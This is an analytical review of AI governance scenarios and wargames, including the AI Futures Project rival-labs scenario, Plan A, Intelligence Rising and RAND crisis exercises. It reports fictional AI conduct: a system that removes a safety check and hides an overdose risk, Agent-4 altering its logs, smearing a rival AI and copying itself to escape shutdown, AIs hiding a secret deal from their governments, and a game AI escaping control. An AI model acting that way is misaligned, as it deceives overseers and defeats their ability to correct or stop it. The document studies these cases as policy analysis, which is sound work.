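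### Two rivals one month behind

The AI Futures Project's rival-labs scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, uses one of those untried moves when Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it. OpenBrain's two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 a month behind, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. The author wrote the scenario on a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the project were heavily involved in choosing the events.

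At first the government treats the three American labs alike. After China steals Agent-2, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on each lab's security team and adds security requirements to the labs' contracts. The labs comply but do not slow down, because any lab that did would lose to the other two.

The companies also rush their systems to market because each needs revenue and investors. In mid-2027 a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's system, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicine. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk of overdoses but had not reported it. The White House responds by sending more federal staff to oversee each company. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the weights of their most advanced models to the Department of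 Energy for national security tests, and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

Congress does much less in AI 2027, where OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house and few people know what they can do. The rival-labs author argues that competition brings powerful systems into public use sooner, and that society takes notice as a result. A close race could plausibly strengthen the government this way, but the scenario depends on an accident that the author chose. One reader commented that the public would forget four deaths within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to get a lasting reaction.

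In October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, as in AI 2027. NeuroMorph and Elaris, which had already discussed a merger, combine under the Elaris name. The President signs an executive order requiring Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment, with the Department of Energy in charge. The AIs design and run hundreds of tests in a week. Agent-4 has already altered its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned.

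The President then orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4, but lets Elaris continue under strict controls. The scenario gives no legal basis for the shutdown order. In AI 2027, stopping Agent-4 means giving up much of the American lead, and the committee splits 6–4 over it. In this variation, a second lab is only slightly behind, so the government can stop the leader's best system and still have another to work with.

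By November DeepCent has overtaken the Americans, with help from the stolen Agent-4 that Washington knows nothing about. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whereas the government in AI 2027 uses the Act in OpenBrain's favour. Elaris now runs more than 300,000 automated researchers and devotes 20 per cent of its compute to alignment and control. The White House creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which makes every decision important to national security.

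A close race between companies therefore lets the government threaten to favour a competitor and use one company's AI to examine another's. But it also prevents the government from getting any one company to slow down alone, even with federal staff inside all of them. The threat to favour a competitor also works only once, because after OpenBrain has lost most of its compute and NeuroMorph has merged, the government needs Elaris against China, much as the government in AI 2027 needs OpenBrain.

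In the commentary, the author writes that the government has by then "nationalized" Elara-3's development. Company leaders still share the decisions, so the arrangement is closer to a partnership backed by compulsion.

Agent-4 survives being shut down because it has already copied itself to small data centres around the world. In November it releases its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a player's account of another wargame, describes a similar failure. The players unplugged the AI's servers worldwide, but took a few months to do it properly, and by then a very capable system was hiding on scattered computers.

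To keep other countries from using Agent-4, the United States threatens sanctions and offers them a share of 15 per cent of its AI compute if they accept inspections. Its closest allies, including Britain, France and Germany, also get votes on the Oversight Committee, but only after the United States needs their help. They can vote on a specific set of high-stakes decisions, such as any step that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, while the Americans alone decide most daily matters. This is a large change from AI 2027, where OpenBrain tells Britain nothing about its best systems.

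More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse the American terms and begin using Agent-4. After an Iranian attack on an Elaris data centre, the three leading AI systems negotiate a settlement, and the governments sign an arms control treaty. Elara-3 tells the White House about the AIs' secret division of space resources, while the other two systems hide it from their governments.

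The outcome is close to AI 2027's slowdown ending. The author says this surprised him, although he borrowed the idea of a jointly designed AI to enforce the treaty from AI 2027, and two other endings he tried ran into problems. He also assumed slightly easier alignment and a US government that reacts "somewhat more competently". The new law and the quick shutdown could result from that extra competence as much as from the number of labs. Using one lab's AI to test another's depends more directly on the changed premise, since it requires at least two labs.

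### The European scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, under the project name "Advanced AI: Possible Futures". The scenarios vary in whether automated AI research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems.

The Centre built the set between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI has tripled the speed of AI research or whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to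 policy, and sorted the rest into about ten types. Outside experts and other scenario groups, including the AI 2027 team, commented on the drafts, so the set is not entirely independent of AI 2027.

One of the nine questions is whether there is a "clear front-runner", a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else. The Centre for Future Generations says this matters because a long lead gives the developer more time for alignment and makes it easier for governments to intervene. OpenBrain's lead of 3 to 9 months would not qualify, so AI 2027 falls between the rival-labs scenario and the Centre's clearest case of a single leader.

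In the Plateau scenario, a private company called FrontierAI leads, but larger models bring diminishing gains, and smaller, cheaper ones become popular. By late 2026, officials and defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either the United States or China a decisive military edge, so they have little reason to seize anything. European governments can still compete, and they announce projects worth billions of euros. One member state's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025.

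In the scenario's first ending, FrontierAI's last huge training run disappoints, investors leave, and useful AI becomes cheap and widely available. In the second, the run succeeds, and within four months the American company OmniAI releases the weights of a comparable system. European governments decline to restrict such releases, because open models let public services use AI without sending sensitive data to a foreign company. A research collective then breaks OmniAI's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. The United States, the EU and China ban the open release of large models, but nobody can withdraw the weights that are already public.

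In Big AI, a few companies hold the most capable systems and Europe stalls because its members disagree. The United States moves towards restricting open models in 2027 after a series of deepfake crises, which removes an alternative European governments might have used. In one ending, "silicon blackmail", the companies control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them. In the rival-labs scenario, by contrast, the President can move one company's compute to another. The existence of several companies does not give a European government the same leverage if all of them, and the chips they use, are under another country's jurisdiction.

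An open model can weaken even a government that has a leading company of its own. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, an open-weight competitor removed the state's leverage over the developer it had funded.

The Centre for Future Generations also included the kind of rivalry that drives AI 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research, the United States is only slightly ahead of China, and no treaty exists. The Centre excluded every combination with an arms race but no automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without such automation. It therefore assumed, rather than found, that governments leave labs alone when progress is slow. Its definition of an escalating rivalry also treats nationalisation, far-reaching partnerships and state investment above $10 billion as equivalent, so the definition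 cannot help readers judge which of these a government would choose.

### Plan A: what the US government should do

In October 2025, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argued that many policy proposals turn out to have problems when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. It also announced that the AI 2027 team would write a scenario about how the US government should act. The AI Futures Project published that scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

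The government starts out about as weak as in AI 2027. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, according to SmarterX, a company that writes about AI in business. After a series of alarming new systems, Washington concludes that it has lost control. The President proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race.

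*Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and power use, expecting to find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips go to licensed data centres, and each government's auditors can inspect the centres in the other's country. Existing companies still train and sell AI there, below a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

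The companies would keep their businesses but lose much of their secrecy. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. A leading lab would then struggle to keep a long lead, because competitors could copy its methods. Other countries, including European ones, would get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but hardly any vote. Astral Codex Ten describes even this as a courtesy, since no other country can really do much with AI. France and Germany thus have less formal influence in the recommended future than in the rival-labs scenario.

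By design, America makes only good choices in this scenario, while other countries behave realistically. The scenario is therefore a fair test of whether China might accept such a deal, but a poor one of whether Washington would offer it. The tabletop game with a cautious American executive had the same limitation.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government in Plan A never takes over the companies. He argued that it already has the legal authority, that a takeover would be popular in an election dominated by AI, and that a president who believed superintelligence was so dangerous would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Plan A offers a partial answer, because a government that controls the chips and can inspect every large data centre may not need to own the companies. The election argument is harder to answer, because candidates would be competing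 for voters who distrust AI companies, and a promise to inspect data centres is less dramatic than a promise to take over the companies.

The deal between the two governments is also incomplete, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, because Plan A has no adequate procedure for settling disputes. If one side thinks the other is doing something unsafe, it can threaten or shut down the other's most valuable investments, and expect the same in return. The companies would have to invest under that threat, with no say in the dispute.

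### What depends on a single leader

The government acts late whether or not a single lab leads. In the rival-labs scenario and in Plan A, as in AI 2027, officials take strong measures only after a theft, a leak or a frightening new system. Security requirements and federal staff inside the labs also appear whether there are three companies or one. Both measures depend on officials believing that AI has great military importance, so neither appears in Plateau.

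Officials also still depend on AI systems to judge other AI systems. A second lab helps by giving them a second opinion, but in the rival-labs scenario the experts still cannot interpret the results with confidence. Plan A relies on AIs from other companies and countries to watch for misbehaviour, and allows much more time.

A close competitor weakens OpenBrain's power to refuse the government. In AI 2027, the President's advisers warn him against damaging the only company that can keep America ahead, and the warning persuades him because no other company is a good substitute. With a competitor a month behind, the same President can shut down OpenBrain's best system and give the company's compute to someone else. Competition also makes the secrecy of early 2027 harder to maintain, since companies that compete for customers have to show what their systems can do.

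The Oversight Committee also depends on there being a single leading company. In both scenarios that include the committee, it supervises one dominant company, which the government has to create first in the rival-labs version. None of these scenarios shows one committee governing three competing labs. Plan A, which keeps several companies competing, replaces the committee with inspectors and a shared limit on capability. A government that wants a committee like the one in AI 2027 would probably have to choose one leading company first.

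## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of states and companies

The AI Futures Project has published little about how its tabletop exercises ended. Intelligence Rising has a fuller record, because three of its designers reviewed the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the game, two governments and two technology companies play against each other, so no single company has OpenBrain's role. Each government has to deal with a company in its own country.

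The game was inspired by a three-person role-play that "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, took part and then developed the idea. In the first versions, players chose their own roles and could do whatever they liked. The designers added fixed teams, numbers and dice in 2019, and moved the game online in 2020. All 43 games used the online version, though some groups played it together in one room.

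### The rules

The four teams are the US government, the Chinese government, an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese company (Tencent or Baidu). *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with two roles per team. Each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab.

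A game has four to six rounds, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. In each round, a team takes two policy actions. At least one must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game. Players can invent any action, such as a new law, a cyberattack or a recruitment drive, but with only two they have to prioritize. Each team must also assign all its AI researchers to projects, openly or in secret.

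Four numbers measure what a team can do:

- Hard power allows military action against other teams.
- Soft power helps a team shape public opinion, pass laws and attract researchers.
- Cyber power is for hacking other teams and defending against their attacks.
- Budget pays for researchers and for increases in the other powers.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt the next ones. It has four levels and two branches, one for language and knowledge of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error. Each discovery opens up products and capabilities that raise a team's numbers. An early language model, for example, adds one unit of researchers and lets a team build a text-completion product, which raises its budget, or automated propaganda, which raises its soft power. New products also cause social problems, which lower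 a shared global stability score if nobody deals with them.

Transformative AI is at the top of the tree. In the game, this means either AGI or a broad set of AI services with a similar combined effect. A team that develops it rolls dice to see whether it is safe. A team wins if its transformative AI is safe, or if one of its four powers stays three points above everyone else's for a full round. Everyone loses if a transformative system is unsafe or global stability reaches zero.

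### An attempt to nationalise Alphabet

Suppose that in the fifth round of a game, Alphabet needs one more discovery to reach transformative AI. During the negotiations, the US team asks for a say in when Alphabet deploys it, and Alphabet refuses. The US team then uses its public action to nationalise the company and its secret action to strengthen the defences around Alphabet's research. Unaware of either move, Alphabet spends its actions on recruitment and puts all its researchers on the last discovery, which the Chinese team secretly tries to steal.

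The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each five or six counts as a success. If the US team gets three dice (a number invented for this example) and needs one success, it has about a 70 per cent chance. A Chinese team trying to nationalise Tencent with the same dice might also need only one success.

The US team must also pass one of the extra checks on American takeovers. If Alphabet challenges the order in court, the two sides enter a contest of soft power, in which each rolls three dice and the side with more successes wins. The chance that the whole takeover succeeds falls to about 23 per cent if the company wins ties, or about 47 per cent if the government does. A facilitator who decides ties in the government's favour would therefore see about twice as many American takeovers as one who favours the company, even if the players behave identically.

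The order will probably fail, and the attempt also uses up one of the US government's policy actions. The government gets only ten of these in a five-round game, which covers ten years. Alphabet's researchers keep working in the meantime. If they make the discovery in this round, the company can deploy its system before the government gets another turn.

### Who played, and how the facilitators remembered it

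Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox helped design the game and between them ran all 43 sessions, sometimes together. The study's fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who ran no sessions, led the review. He gave each facilitator notes on the games that person had run and asked the three to list the main lessons and recurring storylines separately. They then worked together to sort the items on their lists into groups.

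Facilitators filled in an optional form on the main events of only 17 of the 43 games, and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of all the games. For many of the rest, they relied on memories that could be almost four years old. They had also compared notes throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had worked independently.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give very few counts, and instead describe events as happening in "most games", "a few games" or "a large minority of games". A large minority could mean 12 or 20 of the 43 games.

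Most players already had an interest in AI. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Four games were for AI companies, seven for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, and seven for university courses. Governments are not a listed client type, though three games fall under "other". All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Twenty-one games had clients in the UK, seven in the United States and none in China.

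Avin and colleagues still give a reason to take players' choices seriously. They cite experiments in which people tried to predict decisions in real conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, while groups who took on the roles and negotiated with each other were much more accurate. But researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, which nobody can yet do for a government's takeover of a leading lab. The method also depends on players portraying their roles well, and the facilitators found that many of theirs struggled to play Chinese leaders. Even American players found it hard to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

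The table separates the players' part in the main findings from what the designers and facilitators contributed.

| Finding | What players chose | What the rules or the facilitator added |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act late | To work on today's problems | Two actions every two years, and fast technical progress |
| Full takeovers are less common in the US than in China | To try late in the game | Extra checks on American attempts |
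| US companies keep the final say on deployment | To bargain for it | A weak threat of takeover |
| US teams rarely use the Defense Production Act (DPA) | To rely on other measures | Companies that gain power every round |
| US companies deceive their government | To break promises in secret | The right to keep moves secret |
| Theft of research is common | To hack and bribe | A score for cyber power, and dice |
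| Parties break treaties | To defect | A private question from the facilitator |
| No team delays deployment over safety | To go ahead despite an explicit offer to wait | A win for whoever builds safe transformative AI |

### Why governments act late

Government teams mostly respond to harm that has already happened. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, some government players are still working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons while companies are automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing transformative AI. Others take strong safety measures early and then move on to different goals. In one typical pattern, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

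The designers deliberately built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for governments to clean up, unless the governments planned ahead. They also made the technology advance faster than their own forecasts, to show players that progress could surprise them. Actual progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to those forecasts. The limit on policy actions slows governments further. A real US administration can work on chip exports, elections, misinformation and AI safety in the same month, but the team playing it has to drop most of these for two years. Companies have the same limit, but their researchers keep advancing the technology without using an action.

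Government teams could still choose to use an action to inspect the labs, but they rarely made this a priority, even though companies were often hiding something. That choice is better evidence about the players than the general slowness of policy is.

The choice of games also affects this finding. The study excludes every game that used the "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023 to bring recent research on governing advanced AI into the game. One problem it reports is that government players struggled to think of effective regulation, and a policy tree might have helped them. Players in the 43 games had to invent their own policies, whereas real officials have advisers and draft bills.

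American elections added to the disruption. The facilitator rolls dice to decide one every second round, taking account of the economy, unrest and foreign interference. Teams often spent the round before a presidential election trying to win it. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, the new president usually dropped earlier agreements, though much depended on how the players portrayed him.

### Partnerships and takeovers

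In most games, the two governments compete through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Direct competition between the states, which often requires nationalisation, takes place in "a large minority of games". However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues count partnerships as nationalisation in this passage. Elsewhere they describe complete takeovers as acceptable in China but not in the West. They also say governments often attempt a takeover or a partnership near the end of a game, but do not separate the two. Readers therefore cannot work out how often an American team tried to take full control of a company.

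When American teams do try, they usually start late and often end up with a partnership. In one example, they end up with a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. The company tends to keep the final decision on whether to deploy transformative AI, while the government provides military protection, so officials have less influence than in AI 2027, where some of them sit on the committee that votes on Agent-4.

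American teams very rarely use the DPA. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the Act as a way for federal agencies to nationalise companies or take over their operations, which is a broad reading. They suggest that companies escape such measures because they have so much soft power and money by the later rounds. This is partly a result of the game's rules, under which successful products raise a company's budget and soft power, and a company can use soft power to fight a takeover in court. A government that waits until AI looks dangerous will therefore face a stronger company than it would have two rounds earlier.

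The same could be true of real companies, which also gain money, customers and allies as they grow. But the companies in the game differ from many real labs. Alphabet and Microsoft were already among the richest in the world when the designers chose them. Start-ups appear only as outside events, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues count as a weakness because small companies have led much of the progress in AI. A lab that depends on investors and rented data centres might give in to a government sooner than Alphabet would.

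Players also often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, an idea close to the premise of AI 2027. The facilitators accept that the players' view of markets may be realistic, but also suspect a failure of imagination and point to the power of the East India Company in the 18th century. Players who do not believe that a company can become so powerful have less reason to seize it early.

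### American and Chinese companies

The two countries differ sharply in the games. The Chinese government and its company often behave as one team. Facilitators introduce them as separate, and nobody tells them to cooperate, yet the players tend to sit at the same table and plan their moves together. Chinese companies usually do what the state asks, so they are to some degree nationalised from the start, and a formal takeover later changes little.

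American government players spend the early rounds trying to persuade the companies to work with them. The companies usually agree eventually but want something in return, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games, they agree to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, and this research may go ahead in secret. Some company teams refuse after arguing among themselves.

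American companies also deceive their government far more often than Chinese companies deceive theirs. They spend a lot of time telling both governments how important AI safety is. As they get close to transformative AI, many neglect safety or try to get governments to pay for it. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids research on more advanced AI until all safety research is complete, then secretly continues the forbidden research.

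If both governments leave their companies alone, the American companies tend to lead the race to transformative AI. They often neglect safety, particularly when two of them are racing each other, and China sometimes attacks to stop them. Competition between American companies therefore makes a foreign government more likely to intervene by force in Intelligence Rising, whereas in the AI Futures Project's rival-labs scenario it gave the President a way to put pressure on each company.

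It is hard to say how much of this contrast reflects the real countries. The rules contribute to it by making American takeovers harder. No rule required the Chinese teams to act together, so that part comes from the players, who were mostly from Europe and North America. Hardly any of the games took place in Asia. The players' behaviour shows how young, well-educated Westerners with an interest in AI picture Chinese companies. AI 2027 contains the same contrast, but it comes from a similar circle of people, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

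Players also portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and steadier because it faces no elections. The companies are usually more reckless than either government. Over the years, the three facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of other states.

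### Theft, broken treaties and the final decision

Theft of model weights or research secrets is one of the most common events in the games. Governments hack companies, companies hack each other, and Chinese teams bribe Chinese citizens who work for Western labs. Late in the game, the side with more cyber power is often behind in research, which gives it a strong reason to steal. Allies sometimes combine their cyber power to defend a lab, but they can still lose the dice roll. Many teams do not notice the theft until the last rounds, when they find that a rival has caught up.

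Players chose to steal, but the game encouraged them. Every team has a score for cyber power, the introductory slides suggest using it for hacking, and a team with a big enough lead in cyber power wins the game. Dice determine whether a theft succeeds, so the success rate doesn't show how well a real lab could defend itself.

Few games produced a treaty to slow down transformative AI or develop it jointly, and when one did, at least one team with many researchers usually cheated. After the signing, the facilitator may ask each party in private whether it will comply or try to cheat, and explain how hard cheating would be under the treaty's inspections. The question reminds players that they can cheat, which real diplomats already know. The more useful result is that cheating becomes harder when the parties put more work into verification, but this also depends on the facilitator, who decides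 how hard cheating is.

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait. Immediate safety concerns did not lead any team to wait, although many players knew the risks well and had discussed them throughout the game.

This is weaker evidence of how people behave under competitive pressure than it looks, because the end of the game is an unusual situation. Rivals may deploy in the same round, the session is almost over, and a team that waits may never get another chance to win. The players also know that nobody will die if the roll goes badly. A real chief executive would face the consequences, and real labs did pause some of their work in 2026, as a later section describes.

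Some groups paused AI development earlier, before they reached transformative AI, and used the time to check its safety. Their games often ended better, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this cautious approach "perhaps less realistic". The earlier pauses suggest that players are more willing to stop while transformative AI is still some way off.

### Does nationalisation give the best chance of winning?

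Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that nationalisation solves the coordination problem most effectively, especially alongside international agreements, and offers "the greatest chances of achieving the win conditions". They think this is a large part of why China usually does better at developing safe AI.

The reasoning is plausible. Two companies in the same country may both neglect safety because each fears that the other will win the race. If the state controls both, it can tell them to stop racing. An agreement with the other country then removes much of the remaining pressure to race, and a government that controls its companies can promise that they will comply.

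The games offer little support beyond this reasoning. The study does not compare how often teams won with and without nationalisation. Only a few games combined nationalisation with an international agreement, and deception ruined the agreement in some of those. Chinese teams nationalise more easily, but players also portray China as careful about safety, so that care could explain the better results instead of state control.

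The safety rolls also favour nationalisation, because merging projects means fewer rolls have to succeed. Several teams often reach transformative AI in the last round, each rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, three systems give only about a 34 per cent chance of a good ending. Merging the three projects into one would raise that to 70 per cent, even if the government handled safety no better than the companies did. The benefit might be smaller in reality, because projects could share the same flaws, and a merger would also remove rivals who could spot a mistake.

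A team in Intelligence Rising can win without building transformative AI if one of its powers stays far enough ahead. In one example, the Chinese government nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. This counts as a success for China under the rules, but other countries would hardly see it as a good outcome. No team loses points if a government uses the AI it has seized against its own citizens, so the game makes nationalisation look safer than it is. AI 2027 at least gives its committee rules meant to stop a member from taking power.

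The claim is best read as a hypothesis. A designer could test it by running many games in which half the groups start with a nationalised lab and half with a private one, and by adding a way to lose through abuse of power.

The study also gives more modest advice that does not depend on the claim. It recommends that governments examine nationalisation early, so that they do not have to improvise it in a crisis, and take the companies' concerns into account. In the United States, nationalisation might require the DPA or new legislation, with "ample safeguards". The games give some support for starting early, because players tend to attempt takeovers late, when they have little time to plan.

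### The Paris game and newer versions

In September 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a game that Gruetzemacher ran in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, and Gruetzemacher told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

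In the round when human-level AI came within reach, no team assigned any researchers to safety. Gruetzemacher warned the teams that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and that they would do better to work together, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, escaped human control and eventually killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

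The players chose to impose the export ban, neglect safety and deploy, and they made the last two choices after a clear warning. The facilitator probably added the nanotechnology, since under the rules he narrates the consequences. This game, whose players included former officials, fits the earlier finding that teams do not wait at the end. TIME does not mention either government trying to take over a company.

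TIME points out that the organisation behind the game expects very powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years, and that the game's rules assume this. Gruetzemacher said he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong. An exercise with that aim will tend to produce frightening endings, even if a more neutral one would not.

The US government has also run exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the Situation Room with White House science advisers and intelligence officials to play out how the United States and China might act in a race. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. The participants were much closer to real decisions than the players in most games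 of Intelligence Rising, so their choices would be better evidence if they ever became public.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has run Intelligence Rising since 2022, has also developed other games, including Science 2030, which it presented in June 2026 with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder. The game covers the next five years of AI in science, according to SXSW London's session announcement, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, which describes the game's purpose but gives no results.

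## RAND and Canadian exercises: governments in a crisis

The teams in Intelligence Rising compete over 8 to 12 years of game time. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises cover days or weeks, and in most of them all the players work for the same president. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. They learn of a crisis involving AI and have two hours to work out what the president should do.

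### A two-hour cabinet meeting

A session has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and then discuss their aims and the options their fictional staffs have drawn up. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the players have to advise the President again. At the end, they look back at their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it.

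The role-play is light, so a player acting as Treasury Secretary represents the department's interests but need not imitate any real secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months after the exercise, but politics and foreign relations are the same as when it is played unless the briefing changes them.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND set its exercises in crises because it doubts that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents that demand a response. RAND therefore wants to learn which judgements officials struggle with, which capabilities they wish they had, and which plans, or "playbooks", should have been written beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

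The designers write both turns in advance, so the players get the same news in the second turn whatever they recommended in the first. No dice roll or ruling decides whether a measure succeeds. This is closer to a guided discussion than to a wargame by Perla's definition, in which events respond to the players' decisions. The format keeps a facilitator's rulings from shaping the outcome, but it also prevents the exercises from testing whether any of the players' ideas would work.

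RAND runs the exercises on what it calls its Infinite Potential platform. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs over the previous year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 players a run. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations. The published reports cover only some of these, and their counts cannot be added together because RAND uses some scenarios in more than one report.

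### A lab that asks for help

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario that deals directly with a leading lab. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

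The players had to judge whether either claim was true. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted help. Players therefore wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI work at home and abroad, and to have its own staff who could assess it.

Players also debated what was holding the labs back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would help the labs without taking control away from them. Players wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI developers that would allow closer collaboration as the technology became more powerful. Nationalisation is not among the report's key takeaways.

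The premise favours partnership, since the designers have the company approach the government. A cabinet has little reason to discuss compelling a company that is already willing to cooperate. The result might have been different if the designers had announced in the second turn that the company had reached AGI and hidden it.

The players disagreed most about what it would mean for China to reach AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work on AI. Others were prepared to give up some of America's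 lead to reach an understanding with China.

This stemmed from a disagreement about how much time the government had to respond, which came from players' different ideas of what AGI is. A player who pictures a better office assistant will think the government has years, while one who pictures a system that can design its own successor may think the government has weeks, and will have less patience with competitive purchasing or legal review.

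Players in the same run heard the same briefing, so the briefing alone cannot explain why they disagreed. But Predd and colleagues do not report how many players held each view. Some players may have wanted a tough response from the start and adopted the belief that justified it. RAND could test whether beliefs shaped responses or the reverse by telling half the groups that analysts expect the advantage to last and the other half that analysts expect competitors to catch up within months.

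If the link is real, advice about the first-mover advantage would strongly influence how a government treats a leading lab. The lab may be the best-informed source of that advice, but it also has a stake in what the government believes, because a president who thinks the advantage will last is more likely to offer support quickly and with fewer checks.

### Attacks with no clear culprit

Robot Insurgency starts with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

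RAND ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with very different groups:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only a third of the 50 players are listed as current or former officials. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while those in the fourth all came from government. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration. A finding that Smith and colleagues report from all four runs carries more weight than the small number of runs suggests, because officials and analysts reached it separately.

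All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

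In the second turn, all four groups looked for ways to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They also wanted a back channel to China set up in advance for this kind of emergency. Two groups discussed whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, but neither reached agreement.

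AI companies appear mainly as a source of expertise. Players said the government needed to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system very quickly. Many pointed out that most people who could do this work in the private sector, so the government might need a partnership with the labs that it could activate at short notice. Others suggested building the capability inside government. Officials would also depend on manufacturers and operators, some of them foreign, to shut down robots and vehicles.

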